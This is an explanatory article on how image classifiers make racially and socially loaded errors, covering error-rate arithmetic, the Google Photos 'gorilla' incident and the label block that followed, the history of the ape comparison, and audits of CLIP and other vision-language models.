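# Stereotyped and historically loaded errors in deployed machine-learning classifiers

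## What a classifier's error rate counts and what it leaves out

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photo or a sentence, to one or more labels from a list. Classifiers filter spam, tag holiday pictures for searching, remove abusive comments, scan security cameras for guns and compare faces in a crowd with a police watchlist. Developers judge them mainly by how often they are wrong, and many do very well by that measure. Some have still caused public anger, either because a wrong label repeated an old racial insult or because the errors fell mostly on one group of people. Others have set off a dangerous response to a false alarm. A classifier can make such errors and still score well on tests because of how developers build and grade it.

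### From examples to labels

A classifier is built and tested on labelled examples, which are inputs with the right answer already recorded. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes a hypothetical loan system. A team gathers 1,000 records of past borrowers, each with details such as income and occupation and a label for whether the person repaid. The team trains the model on 600 of them, using a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the labels. It uses another 100 to choose between rival versions of the model. It holds back the last 300 until the end, and the finished model's results on them are its test score.

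A trained model usually produces a number, and someone has to choose how to turn it into a label. The simplest way is to set a threshold, the score above which the system applies the label. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson in Google's machine-learning course, describes a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. Both go to the spam folder at a threshold of 0.5, but only the first does at 0.95, even though the model hasn't changed. A higher threshold generally means fewer false alarms and more missed spam.

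A model with many possible labels gives each one a score and often picks the highest. A photo that scores 0.41 for "fox", 0.38 for "dog" and 0.21 for "cat" gets the label "fox". This rule always produces a label, even for a photo of a teapot, unless the developers add a minimum score or a "none of these" option. The person looking at the photo sees only the word "fox" and can't tell that "dog" scored almost as high.

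Researchers compare classifiers using a benchmark, a fixed set of examples with known answers. A summary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes the method as "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set." Researchers hope that a good score on examples not used in training predicts good results in use. That depends on the test examples resembling those the classifier will process later, which Suresh and Guttag warn is not guaranteed.

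### Counting the errors

Suppose a spam filter classifies 10,000 test emails, 500 of which are spam. A confusion matrix sorts the results by whether each email was spam and whether the filter labeled it as spam.

| | Spam | Ordinary mail |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter marks it as spam** | 460 (true positives) | 60 (false positives) |
| **Filter lets it through** | 40 (false negatives) | 9,440 (true negatives) |

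A false positive is a label or alarm applied where it does not belong, and a false negative is one that the system misses. If a spam filter sorts 10,000 emails, 500 of them spam, and makes 60 false positives and 40 false negatives, its overall error rate is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. The developers could advertise it as 99% accurate. The false positive rate is 60 out of 9,500 ordinary emails, or about 0.63%, and the false negative rate is 40 out of 500 spam emails, or 8%. The filter marks 520 emails as spam, and 460 of them are spam, so its precision, the share of marked emails that really are spam, is about 88%.

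How these rates combine depends on the base rate, the share of inputs that belong to the class being detected. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University give the overall error rate as the false positive rate times the share of ordinary mail, plus the false negative rate times the share of spam. Here, 0.63% × 0.95 + 8% × 0.05 gives the overall 1%.

If the same filter is used in an office where only one email in 10,000 is spam, then out of a million emails it catches 92 of the 100 spam messages and wrongly flags about 6,300 ordinary ones. The overall error rate falls from 1% to about 0.63%, but the chance that a flagged message is really spam drops from 88% to under 2%. The error rate therefore improves even though the filter is worse for anyone searching the spam folder for missing messages. Google points out in the same course that a useless model that never flags anything is still 99%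 accurate when its target appears 1% of the time.

Adding 60 to 40 also treats a lost job offer and an unwanted advertisement as equally bad. In Suresh and Guttag's loan example, a deserving applicant fears being wrongly refused, while the lender worries more about a loan that nobody repays. The error rate counts each as one error. *Classification*, a chapter in a textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, shows that if every error has a cost of 1 and every correct answer a cost of 0, the best possible classifier predicts yes whenever the probability of a yes is above one half. So the natural-looking threshold of 0.5 already assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. The lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University point out that developers who simply minimise the error rate have accepted some ratio between the costs, and "We might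 not like that ratio if we think about it consciously." The usual alternative is a cost matrix, a table that gives each kind of error its own cost.

### What an average conceals

The filter's overall error rate of 1% doesn't show how its 100 errors are distributed among senders. Suppose that 300 of the 10,000 test emails, or 3%, are ordinary letters from people in Nigeria, and that the filter has learned to associate Nigerian place names with a well-known type of scam. If all 60 false positives are among these letters, the filter is wrong about 20% of them. It makes the other 40 errors on the remaining 9,700 emails, an error rate of about 0.4%.

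Developers can lower that 1% error rate just as much without finding the problem. If they correctly classify 20 more of the Nigerian letters, the overall rate falls to 0.8%, the same as if they catch 20 more pieces of spam from everybody else. A group that makes up 1% of a test set could be misclassified every time without pushing the overall rate above 1%. Reporting error rates separately for each group, known as disaggregated evaluation, would expose this, provided that somebody thought of the group beforehand.

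*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports the same pattern in a real medical classifier. Among men with a high body mass index, the classifier was 89% accurate but caught only about 10% of the true cases. The margin of error on that 10% is as large as the figure itself, so the exact number deserves little weight. Among patients with support devices, the classifier was 91% accurate and caught 15% of the true cases, with a much narrower margin. Accuracy can be high despite so many missed cases when few patients in a subgroup have the condition, because a model that labels nearly every patient healthy will then nearly always be right.

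A benchmark can also miss an error because the error is rare. Suppose a photo labeller makes one appalling mistake in every million photos. A benchmark of 10,000 photos has about a 99% chance of containing no instance of it, and the developers would need to check roughly three million photos to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If users then upload a billion photos, the labeller will make the mistake about a thousand times. Google said in 2025 that Google Photos held more than 9 trillion photos and videos. At the same error rate, labelling that collection once would produce some 9 million of these mistakes.

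### What a label means, and where people use it

An error rate counts mistakes without measuring the harm they do. A thousand kettles mislabeled "toaster" would raise it as much as a thousand Black people mislabeled "gorilla", the tag Google Photos put on a picture of two Black friends in 2015, though the second would be an outrage and not just a nuisance. The "gorilla" error is a *historically loaded association*, which pairs a group with a label that carries the meaning of past degradation or exclusion, whatever caused the pairing. The cause may be as ordinary as poor lighting or a shortage of dark-skinned faces in the training photos, but the label is insulting because people have long used that comparison to deny that Black people are human.

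Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, observe that the tag and the photo are a problem only in combination, which makes the error hard to screen for. A developer can delete slurs from a list of labels, but "gorilla" is a good label for a gorilla. Katzman and colleagues think it is probably impossible to identify every bad combination in advance.

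A *context failure* is an error, or a harmful effect of an output, that arises because a classifier is used in a different setting from the one its developers built and tested it for. If an app that names mushrooms for hobby photographers confuses two species, the usual result is a wrong caption in a photo album. The same mistake can kill someone who relies on the app to forage for food, even though the label itself is harmless and insults no group.

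One way to tell a context failure from a degrading error is to imagine the same output in another setting. The mushroom error would be harmless again in a photo album, but the "gorilla" label is degrading in an album, a search engine or a museum catalogue. An error can also be both. Suppose a shop installs a camera system whose makers tested it on actors staging thefts in summer clothes, and in January it starts to flag Black customers in bulky coats as "shoplifter". This is a context failure because the makers didn't test the system on people in winter coats, and it is degrading because calling Black customers shoplifters repeats an old accusation. More testing with coats would reduce the number of flags, but the remaining ones would still repeat that accusation.

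### Harm to opportunities and harm to standing

Researchers also distinguish allocational harm, the unfair denial of a resource, opportunity or liberty, from representational harm, which damages a social group's standing through the way its members are depicted or described. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, helped spread the distinction in a 2017 lecture, which Gizmodo reported in *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*. Her example of allocational harm was a bank's system that keeps refusing mortgages to women, and one of her examples of representational harm was the "gorilla" label.

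A system's output can demean people and also deny them opportunities. Crawford cited work by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. That association is degrading by itself, and an employer who searches for an applicant's name may also reject the applicant because of it.

Allocational harm has had most of the attention. In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) say this is because it fitted most of the real cases that worried people, such as credit and hiring, and because loans and jobs are easier to count than respect. In image tagging, where a wrong tag seldom stops anyone from getting a loan, Katzman and colleagues tried to address the neglect of other harms by identifying four types of representational harm.

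Reifying means treating a social group as if it were a fixed, natural category that anyone can identify from a person's appearance, as a system does when it sorts every face into "man" or "woman". Stereotyping means repeating an over-general belief that keeps a group in a lower social position. The standard example is tagging photos of female doctors "nurse". Demeaning means casting a group as less worthy of respect, as the "gorilla" tag does, or the tag "costume" on a religious group's wedding clothes. Erasing means failing to recognise a group or things tied to its identity, as when a system does not apply the tag "person" to people in hijabs. Katzman and colleagues separately discuss the harm of denying individuals the chance to self-identify, which *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) counts as a fifth type.

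Several of these harms can occur without any error. Katzman and colleagues describe taggers that tend to give men tags about their professions and women tags about their looks. Even if every tag is correct, together they suggest that men matter for their work and women for their appearance. If a system appears to assign gender perfectly from photos, Katzman and colleagues treat that as a symptom of reification, because nobody can reliably tell gender from appearance and a perfect score suggests that the answer key contains the same mistake. Fixing one harm can also cause another. Removing the tag "menorah" prevents a tagger from misapplying it, but leaves Jewish users with a service that cannot tag one correctly.

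The categories of representational harm are less precise than a count of false positives. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) argue in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* that the usual high-level definitions lack the detail needed for valid measurement. Writing about language systems, they distinguish what a system does (stereotyping, demeaning or erasing) from the resulting harm, the further entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy. This distinction is clearer, but the effect on a hierarchy is surely harder to observe than a bad tag.

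*Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines how people react to such errors. The team asked 80 people in the United States which of 80 everyday objects they associated stereotypically with men or women. Only 13 objects, including handbags (women) and trucks (men), were seen as stereotyped by more than half of the people asked about them. Nobody saw keyboards as stereotyped, although earlier research had treated them as stereotypically male. The team then showed people mock search results with different kinds of false positive. Errors that reinforced a stereotype, such as finding a non-existent oven in a photo of a woman, felt more harmful than neutral errors, and more so to women than to men. These errors had little immediate effect on participants' measured beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, but the experiment could not test the effect of seeing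 such results for years.

People consider some errors worse than others, so a measure that counts all errors equally does not reflect their judgement. In the study by Wang and colleagues, men tended to find it more harmful when the system wrongly detected cosmetics in photos of men than in photos of women, possibly because they felt it threatened their masculinity. A developer who minimised complaints instead of the error rate would therefore shift those errors onto women and reinforce the stereotype. Wang and colleagues conclude that harm cannot be the only guide to which errors to fix, and that developers also need to ask who is experiencing it and why.

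## Google Photos and the label "gorilla"

Google Photos stores people's pictures online and groups them by what they show, so that users can search for "beach" or "dog" without tagging anything. Google released it as a stand-alone app in May 2015. According to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), Jacky Alciné, a web developer in Brooklyn, saw on June 28 that the app had sorted his photos into labelled groups. It had recognised his brother's graduation, but it had put a series of concert photos of him and a friend, both of whom are Black, under "Gorillas".

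Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter and wrote, "My friend's not a gorilla." CBS News reported in *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* that the other groups in the screenshot, including airplanes, skyscrapers, bikes and cars, looked correct. The wrong label covered about 80 photos, according to The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren’t Racist?* (2021), and Alciné wrote that the app was doing this only with pictures of him and that one friend. The errors clustered because whatever caused the model to mislabel one picture of the pair also caused it to mislabel dozens more, so a tester with different friends could have looked through thousands of photos and seen nothing wrong.

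Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer at Google, replied within about two hours, calling the error "100% Not OK" and asking for permission to examine the data in Alciné's account. A first repair didn't work, according to a 2015 news report in the AI Incident Database, and Google then stopped tagging any photo "gorilla". The episode took 14 hours by WNYC's count. Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry".

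Google removed both the label and the ability to search for it, which Time.Graphics' *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People ‘Gorillas’* (2015) described as a temporary step. IBTimes UK's *Google racist blunder* quotes Zunger as also promising longer-term work on better recognition of dark-skinned faces and on a list of words to be careful about in photos of people. Unlike removing the label altogether, such a list helps only if the software can tell that there is a person in the photo, which it may have failed to do with Alciné and his friend.

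### Why this comparison is an insult

Europeans and Americans spent centuries likening Black people to apes, and did so to justify how they treated them.

In *Not Yet Human* (2008), the psychologists Goff, Eberhardt and colleagues trace the comparison of Black people to apes to early European accounts of West Africa, which described the inhabitants as closer to apes than to the explorers. Scholars later presented it as science. In the 18th and 19th centuries, Christoph Meiners and Louis Agassiz claimed that non-white people had a separate origin, as Kayser-Bril recounts in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*. Other theorists imagined a scale with monkeys and apes at the bottom, white people at the top and Africans in between. Defenders of slavery and racial hierarchy used this to argue that Africans were lazy, aggressive and in need of control.

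By the early 20th century the image was common in popular culture, and many film scholars read *King Kong* (1933) as a racist warning about interracial romance. Organisers of "ethnographic exhibitions" displayed people behind fences or alongside animals. The last such event in Europe, according to Kayser-Bril, took place in France in 1994. Some American police also continued to use the comparison. Shortly before the beating of Rodney King, a Black motorist, in Los Angeles in 1991, one of the officers who beat him described a domestic dispute between a Black couple as "something right out of Gorillas in the Mist".

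Goff and colleagues tested whether the association between Black people and apes still affected people who would never voice it. In their first experiment, they flashed pictures at 121 male students at Stanford for 30 milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to notice them. A third of the students were shown Black faces, a third white faces and a third a meaningless drawing. Each student then watched drawings of animals emerge from visual noise over 41 frames, at half a second a frame, and pressed a key when he recognised the animal. Students shown the meaningless drawing needed 22.8 frames on average to recognise an ape, compared with 20.2 for those shown Black faces and 26.2 for those shown white faces. For other animals, such as ducks and squirrels, both groups shown faces needed about 23. White and non-white students showed the same pattern, and their scores on a questionnaire about racism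 did not predict the effect.

The link also worked in reverse. After an unnoticed drawing of an ape, white students were quicker to spot a dot where a Black face had just been than one where a white face had been. Ape drawings also drew attention to the Black face when the researchers replaced the white faces with Asian ones, which counts against the idea that apes bring any outsider to mind.

In a fourth experiment, 65 white students sorted names and animal words with two keys. They were faster when typically Black names shared a key with apes than when they shared one with big cats, even though students in a pretest had rated big cats as more violent and more African. Only 9% of the 65 said they knew of a stereotype that Black people are like apes, barely more than the 6% who claimed to know a stereotype, included as a check, that Black people like to whisper. The stereotype that Black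 people are violent was known to 94%. A team of people like these students could easily have left apes out of a list of insulting labels their software might produce.

In the fifth experiment, the researchers exposed 115 white male students, without their noticing, to words for either apes or big cats, then showed them a video of police beating a suspect. A mug shot at the start led some students to think the suspect was Black and others to think he was white. The students rated how justified the beating was on a scale from 1 to 7. When they thought the suspect was Black, the average was 3.88 after ape words and 2.90 after big-cat words. When they thought he was white, the ape words made no significant difference.

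Goff and colleagues also examined newspaper coverage of 153 Philadelphia murder cases in which the defendant could be sentenced to death. They counted uses of 35 words that readers linked to apes, such as "brute", "savage" and "jungle". The coverage contained an average of 8.5 such words for Black defendants and 2.2 for white ones. Among Black defendants, the average was 12.7 for those whom juries sentenced to death and 6.2 for those they spared, after the researchers adjusted for the amount of coverage, the severity of the crime and several other factors.

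This last result is the most alarming and also the least well supported. Only 15 of the defendants were white. The word list includes "hunt", "net" and "trap", which are common in any crime reporting, although the researchers read each word in context. A reporter may also write "savage" because a killing was especially brutal in ways that a severity score doesn't fully capture. The laboratory experiments used small samples of male students, only seven of whom were Black, all in the first experiment.

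A much larger set of experiments broadly supports the finding by Goff and colleagues. Morehouse, Maddox and Banaji (2022), in *All Human Groups Are Human, but Some Are More Human Than Others*, tested 34,997 people and found that white participants associated "human", as opposed to "animal", more with white people than with Black, Hispanic or Asian people. They tested animals in general rather than apes, so the association they found is broader than the one Goff and colleagues described.

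### What caused the error

Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology told The New York Times for *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) that Google had not put enough photos of Black people in its training data and had not asked enough employees to try the feature before launch. The error does not mean that the software had learned a racist idea.

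Their first explanation fits how classifiers learn, because a model in training will use any visual cue that helps it match the labels. If nearly all the people in the training photos have light skin, the model can label most of them correctly by relying partly on skin colour. A dark-skinned face may then score lower for "person" and higher for an animal with a dark face. If "gorilla" scores even slightly higher than "person", the model may choose that label.

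Zunger made a similar point in 2015, writing that Google "used to have a problem" with people of all races being labeled as dogs, for similar reasons. If he was right, the model had general trouble telling people from animals, and the shortage of dark-skinned faces in its training data may only have determined which people it mistook for which animal.

People outside Google don't know how many photos the model learned from, what share of them showed Black people, what score "gorilla" received on Alciné's pictures or what threshold it had to pass. Google Research's *Improving Photo Search*, from 2013, described an earlier system for the social network Google+ that chose among about 2,000 visual classes, but the 2015 model may have been quite different. They also don't know how many other users got the label or how often the app tagged white people as animals, so they can't work out how much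 worse it was for Black users. Alciné asked at the time what kind of images had gone into the training. Kayser-Bril suggests two possible causes besides the shortage of photos. The people who tagged the training images may have used racist terms on purpose, or the engineers may never have made equal treatment one of the model's goals. He argues that without an independent audit nobody can tell which it was. The employees' account is the best evidence, but it comes from two unnamed people speaking eight years later.

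### Searching for gorillas in 2018 and 2023

The temporary removal was still in place when WIRED tested Google Photos for *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018). The magazine loaded 40,000 images into the app, many of them of animals. The app was good at finding pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company was blocking all four words.

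The details suggest that Google had blocked words and left the model's ability to recognise animals mostly alone. Searches for "baboon", "gibbon" and "orangutan" all worked. A search for "colobus" found colobus monkeys unless the user added the word "monkey". When WIRED uploaded 20 photos of chimpanzees and gorillas, some turned up under "forest", "jungle" or "zoo". The magazine also uploaded more than 10,000 pictures of people from facial-recognition research. Searches for "black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white photographs of men and women of any race, and "African american" returned a picture of a grazing antelope.

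Five years later, The New York Times tested four companies' services with 44 images. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. It no longer found baboons or orangutans either, so Google had apparently widened the block since 2018. The only primates it found were lemurs, which look much less like people. A Google spokesman said the company had decided that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm."

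Apple Photos behaved in nearly the same way. It found most kinds of animals but few primates, and the only result for "gorilla" was a picture of a roll of Gorilla Tape with the word written on it. Apple declined to comment, so its block is an inference from the results. Older complaints support that inference. In *Suggested Searches in Apple Photos* (2019), an iPhone user searched for "gorilla" and got nothing, although he had photos of gorillas. In *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), another user wrote on Apple's support forum that "monkey" found nothing while "animals" brought up all his monkeys, so the phone had evidently classified them as animals.

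The results from the other two services are harder to interpret. Microsoft OneDrive found no animals at all, so we can infer little about race from its failure to find gorillas. Amazon Photos did return gorillas, but along with many other primates, and its results for other animals were just as imprecise.

Forty-four images are enough to reveal a block, because an app's failure to find even one clear photo of a gorilla is suspicious. Testing whether any of these services would still confuse a Black person with an ape would take many thousands of photos of people, and in Google's and Apple's apps the block hides the label a tester would be looking for.

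### The same confusion in other products

Some years after Alciné's tweet, Google tested a version of its Nest home-security camera that was meant to tell familiar people from strangers. It mistook some Black people for animals. Google fixed the problem before customers got the product, according to a former employee who spoke to The New York Times. Testing caught the error, but the case shows that blocking the word "gorilla" in Google Photos had not prevented similar confusion in another Google product.

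Apple's problem became known when a lawyer in Berlin, identified only as Roy A., told the research group AlgorithmWatch that his iPhone 8 had filed pictures of Black people under "Animal". Kayser-Bril, who works there, looked into it. A slight change to one of the images removed the label. The phone's labelling was erratic in general, and it had once labelled a white colleague's children "Animal" too.

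Kayser-Bril then ran the original picture and the altered one through Google Vision, an image-labelling service that Google sells to other companies. Google Vision gave the label "Mammals" only to the version with darker skin. In further tests on cartoon characters, darkening the skin was usually enough to make the service label a human as an animal. These tests isolate the cause better than anything known about the 2015 incident, because only the skin colour changes. But they used drawings, which a model may handle differently from photographs, and Kayser-Bril doesn't say how many he tried. A Google director called the result "unacceptable" and said that several teams were investigating.

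In 2021, Facebook users who had watched a newspaper's video featuring Black men were shown an automated prompt asking whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". Facebook apologised and switched off the feature. The Google case had been famous for six years by then. Facebook's prompt was also more public than a label in a private album, since anyone who watched the video might see it.

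The obvious remedy is to collect more photos of dark-skinned people, and Google says it has made its image collections more diverse. But this can be done badly, as in 2019, when Google hired contractors to add more dark-skinned faces to the data for a phone's face-recognition feature and they reportedly targeted homeless people and students for the scans. Google executives called the reports "very disturbing".

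### Can the apps find gorillas in 2026?

Both companies have since changed how their photo search works. Google now offers Ask Photos, which runs on its Gemini models and accepts questions such as "What did I eat on my trip to Barcelona?" (Google, *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*). Apple lets users of its newer software describe a picture in ordinary language, and in June 2026 it announced that it had rebuilt search across its devices. Bort says the rebuild is meant to fix the failure to find photos, among other things (*Apple rebuilds Search across iOS, iPadOS, and macOS*, 2026).

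To keep blocking "gorilla" in a search that accepts any description, a company would have to filter the words users type or the results they see, because there is no short list of labels to delete it from. Nobody appears to have published a careful test of "gorilla" on either app since 2023, so it is uncertain whether the blocks are still in place.

The hints about Google suggest some kind of block. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reports complaints that Ask Photos often struggles to find a monkey at the zoo, but also that it struggles with many other things. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* states that the app still refuses to label gorillas nearly a decade on, but describes no test. The most useful clue is in Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (August 2026), which describes a user who got no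 results for "weed", "cannabis" or "marijuana" in Ask Photos or the older search, while "hemp" brought up the pictures. This closely resembles what happened with "colobus" and "monkey" in 2018. If the user's account is right, Google Photos still blocks particular words under the new system, and "gorilla" could well be one of them. There is no similar evidence for Apple.

### The argument over the block

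Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and co-founded its Ethical AI group, supported removing the label "at least for a while". She told The New York Times that one has to weigh how often anyone needs to label a gorilla against the harm of repeating the stereotype. At Google's scale even a one-in-a-billion error will surface, and she called such an error "the poisoned needle in a haystack." The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told WNYC in 2015 that teaching a machine to avoid every mistake of this type would take thousands or millions of examples.

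Blocking the label "gorilla" also does little harm, because no group of people depends on it as Jewish users may depend on "menorah". The block mostly affects people searching for their zoo photos, who can still find them by scrolling. Whether it is justified depends on how one weighs failing to label gorillas against labeling people as gorillas.

Critics worry mainly about what the block conceals. Abeba Birhane, a researcher who studies bias in AI, wrote in a 2023 post quoted by Business2Community that Google and Apple had removed the primates instead of addressing the root cause. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist at Rice University, suspected that both companies' software could by then tell people from apes and that the companies kept the block because they feared for their reputations. He still asked how anyone could trust the software in other settings. Google's image-search tool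 Lens gave no label for a picture of a gorilla in 2023 but returned pictures of other gorillas as visual matches, which gives his suspicion some support. Alciné said he would "forever have no faith in this A.I." when he was told that the block was still there.

Blocking one word also leaves neighbouring labels in place. WIRED found some of its ape photos under "jungle" and "zoo", and a photo of a person the model mistook for an ape could presumably appear there too. Apple's software hid monkeys from a search for "monkey", but Kayser-Bril found that it could still file Black people under "Animal". Google has sometimes used a milder remedy. In 2020, AlgorithmWatch showed that Google's service labelled a thermometer "gun" in a dark-skinned hand and "tool" when a light overlay covered the same hand. Google then began to show "gun" only when the software's confidence was high. This keeps the label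 available but does not prevent errors made with high confidence.

Mitchell's argument is about whether users should see the label, while the critics' main complaint is that nobody outside Google can check the model. Google could answer that complaint while keeping the label blocked for users. It could run the unblocked model on a large set of photos of people and publish how often it mistakes them for animals, broken down by skin tone. That would show whether the work since 2015 had fixed the fault.

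## Image models that match people to words such as "animal" and "criminal"

Google could block "gorilla" because it controlled its photo app's list of labels. Many newer image models have no fixed list. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. The user types in the possible labels and CLIP picks the one that best fits the picture, so the user's choice of labels helps determine what errors the model can make.

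### How CLIP picks a label

CLIP has two encoders, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. OpenAI trained the encoders together on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying text. Training adjusted both encoders to give a picture and its own text similar vectors, and a picture and another picture's text dissimilar ones. The vector for "a photo of a dog" therefore ends up close to the vectors for photos of dogs, although nobody gave the model a category called "dog".

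To classify a photo, a user writes candidate phrases. The software encodes the photo and each phrase as vectors and measures the cosine similarity between the photo and each phrase, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It picks the phrase with the highest similarity. The software can also turn the similarities into percentages. It multiplies each one by 100 and applies a function called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each result and divides by the total for all the phrases.

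Suppose a man's portrait has a similarity of 0.25 to "a photo of a man", 0.26 to "a photo of a criminal" and 0.15 to "a photo of a teapot". These similarities convert to about 27% for "man", 73% for "criminal" and almost nothing for "teapot". The 73% means only that "a photo of a criminal" matched the portrait slightly better than the other phrases on the list did, and it is not the probability that the man is a criminal. Without "criminal" on the list, "man" would have scored nearly 100%.

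In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) measured how much the model's accuracy depends on the captions it can choose from. They gave it 515 images from surveillance cameras, with at least six captions for each, and it picked the right caption 91.8% of the time. When they added a caption that was nearly right, such as one with a red car instead of a white one, accuracy fell to 51.1%.

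### OpenAI's own audit

Radford and colleagues also tested for insulting errors. They had CLIP classify 10,000 pictures using 21 labels. The pictures came from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race, gender and age. Fourteen of the labels combined a race with a gender. The other seven were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person", none of which could be correct for a photo of a face.

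| FairFace group | Given a non-human label | Given a crime-related label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9% of faces, and it did so for Black faces nearly twice as often as for the group with the next-highest rate. Google Photos had made the same historically loaded association six years earlier, with a very different kind of model.

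White faces got the crime-related labels most often, contrary to the familiar stereotype. The choice of labels may be part of the reason. In a separate test, CLIP identified the race of only 58.3% of white faces, compared with 91.3% of all the others. People who caption photos seldom mention that somebody is white, so the label "white man" may match a white man's face poorly, which would make CLIP more likely to choose "criminal" instead. Radford and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but it fits their figures. Men got crime-related labels more often than women, at 16.5% against 9.8%.

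CLIP mislabeled the youngest people most often. It gave crime-related labels to about 18% of people aged 20 or under, compared with about 12% of those between 20 and 60, and non-human labels to 14% of the younger group. When Radford and colleagues added the label "child" and reran the test, the share of children aged 3 to 9 who got either a crime-related or a non-human label fell from 35.0% to 4.3%. The share fell from 29.5% to 14.7% at ages 10 to 19 and hardly changed among adults.

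The original list had no good label for a six-year-old, so the model chose a bad one. Adding "child" helped teenagers less, presumably because the word describes them less well, and a label such as "teenager" might have helped them too. Radford and colleagues call the choice of labels "class design" and warn that different words would have given different results. They also describe their tests as exploratory.

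### Does more training data help?

Models trained on more images usually make fewer mistakes. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested whether this also holds for insulting mistakes. They used 14 publicly available CLIP models. Some were trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million images and captions from the web, and others on a later LAION collection of 2 billion. They compared models of the same design to isolate the effect of the data.

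The test photos were 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everybody has a neutral expression and wears the same grey T-shirt. Clothing, lighting and pose therefore can't explain a difference between groups. The labels were OpenAI's seven insulting ones plus "human being".

In the largest model, the bigger dataset raised the share of men labelled "criminal" from 12% to 77% for Black men, from 2% to 71% for Latino men, from 8% to 61% for white men and from 0% to 29% for Asian men. In a smaller model, the bigger dataset lowered the share from 99% to 80% for Black men and from 98% to 51% for Latino men.

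The extra data mostly moved Black men from "suspicious person" to "criminal", so the jump from 12% to 77% is less dramatic than it looks. In the same model, the share of Black men labelled "suspicious person" fell by 65 percentage points, while the share labelled "human being" rose by about one point. For some other groups, the "human being" share changed much more. It fell by 56 points for White women, most of whom moved to "suspicious person" and the rest to "criminal", and rose by 50 points for Asian men. In another of the small designs, it rose for every group, by between 15 and 55 points.

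Birhane and colleagues conclude that larger datasets worsen racial stereotypes, but their evidence comes from one large model design and photos of 197 Black people. They acknowledge that different labels or wording could reverse the results. The phrase "a photo of a human being" may match portraits poorly because people rarely caption them that way. Their safer finding is that a larger dataset does not reliably remove the problem.

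The models almost never chose the animal labels. This is much better than CLIP's result in 2021, when it chose them for 14.4% of Black faces. However, the newer models were tested on sharp studio portraits, which are easier to recognise as people than the varied FairFace pictures used to test CLIP.

### Faces against a thousand object names

*The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, a much larger test by Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues at Meta (2024), found that models still confused people with animals. The researchers used more than 70,000 videos of about 8,500 people, who had stated their own age and gender. They cropped the videos to the face and gave several models 1,002 labels to choose from. A thousand were the standard object and animal names for testing image classifiers, and the other two were "people" and "face".

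Twenty of the labels counted as harmful when applied to a person: 18 kinds of primate, plus "pig" and "cockroach". A result counted as harmful if at least three of the five closest labels were among those 20. Averaged over the models, this happened to 72.9% of people with the darkest skin type and 21.6% of those with lighter skin.

These rates are high partly because of the scoring rule. Only two of the labels plainly describe a human face. A model could rank "face" first and "people" second, and the result would still count as harmful if the next three labels were monkeys, which look more like people than anything else on the list. But the rule can't explain the gap between skin tones, since every face was scored against the same labels.

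The gap also appeared in every model tested, while the direction of the gender gap varied. One version of CLIP gave harmful labels to 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men, while BLIP-2, a newer model, gave them to 33.6% of women and 45.7% of men. The errors clustered on particular people, as they had with Jacky Alciné's friend. For 245 of the 5,566 people in the newer of the two video collections, every video produced a harmful result. Face masks reduced the errors considerably, so the models may have been relying on the mouth and nose.

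BLIP-2 did better than CLIP on standard benchmarks. Its rates of harmful results were 44.5% for people with darker skin and 6.7% for people with lighter skin, both well below the averages for all the models. But people with darker skin were nearly seven times as likely as people with lighter skin to get a harmful result, compared with about three times for CLIP. Hazirbas and colleagues treat this as a worsening because the ratio grew, though it was an improvement in the number of people insulted. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) had argued that a higher benchmark score doesn't by itself make a model better to deploy. In this case, the benchmark scores don't measure either the larger ratio or the drop in the number of people insulted.

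### ImageNet's categories for people

The thousand standard labels come from ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images that drove much of the progress in image recognition after 2009. The full collection has 21,841 categories, which its makers took from WordNet, a database of English words begun at Princeton University in the 1980s. They collected pictures for each noun from image search engines and paid online workers to confirm which pictures matched.

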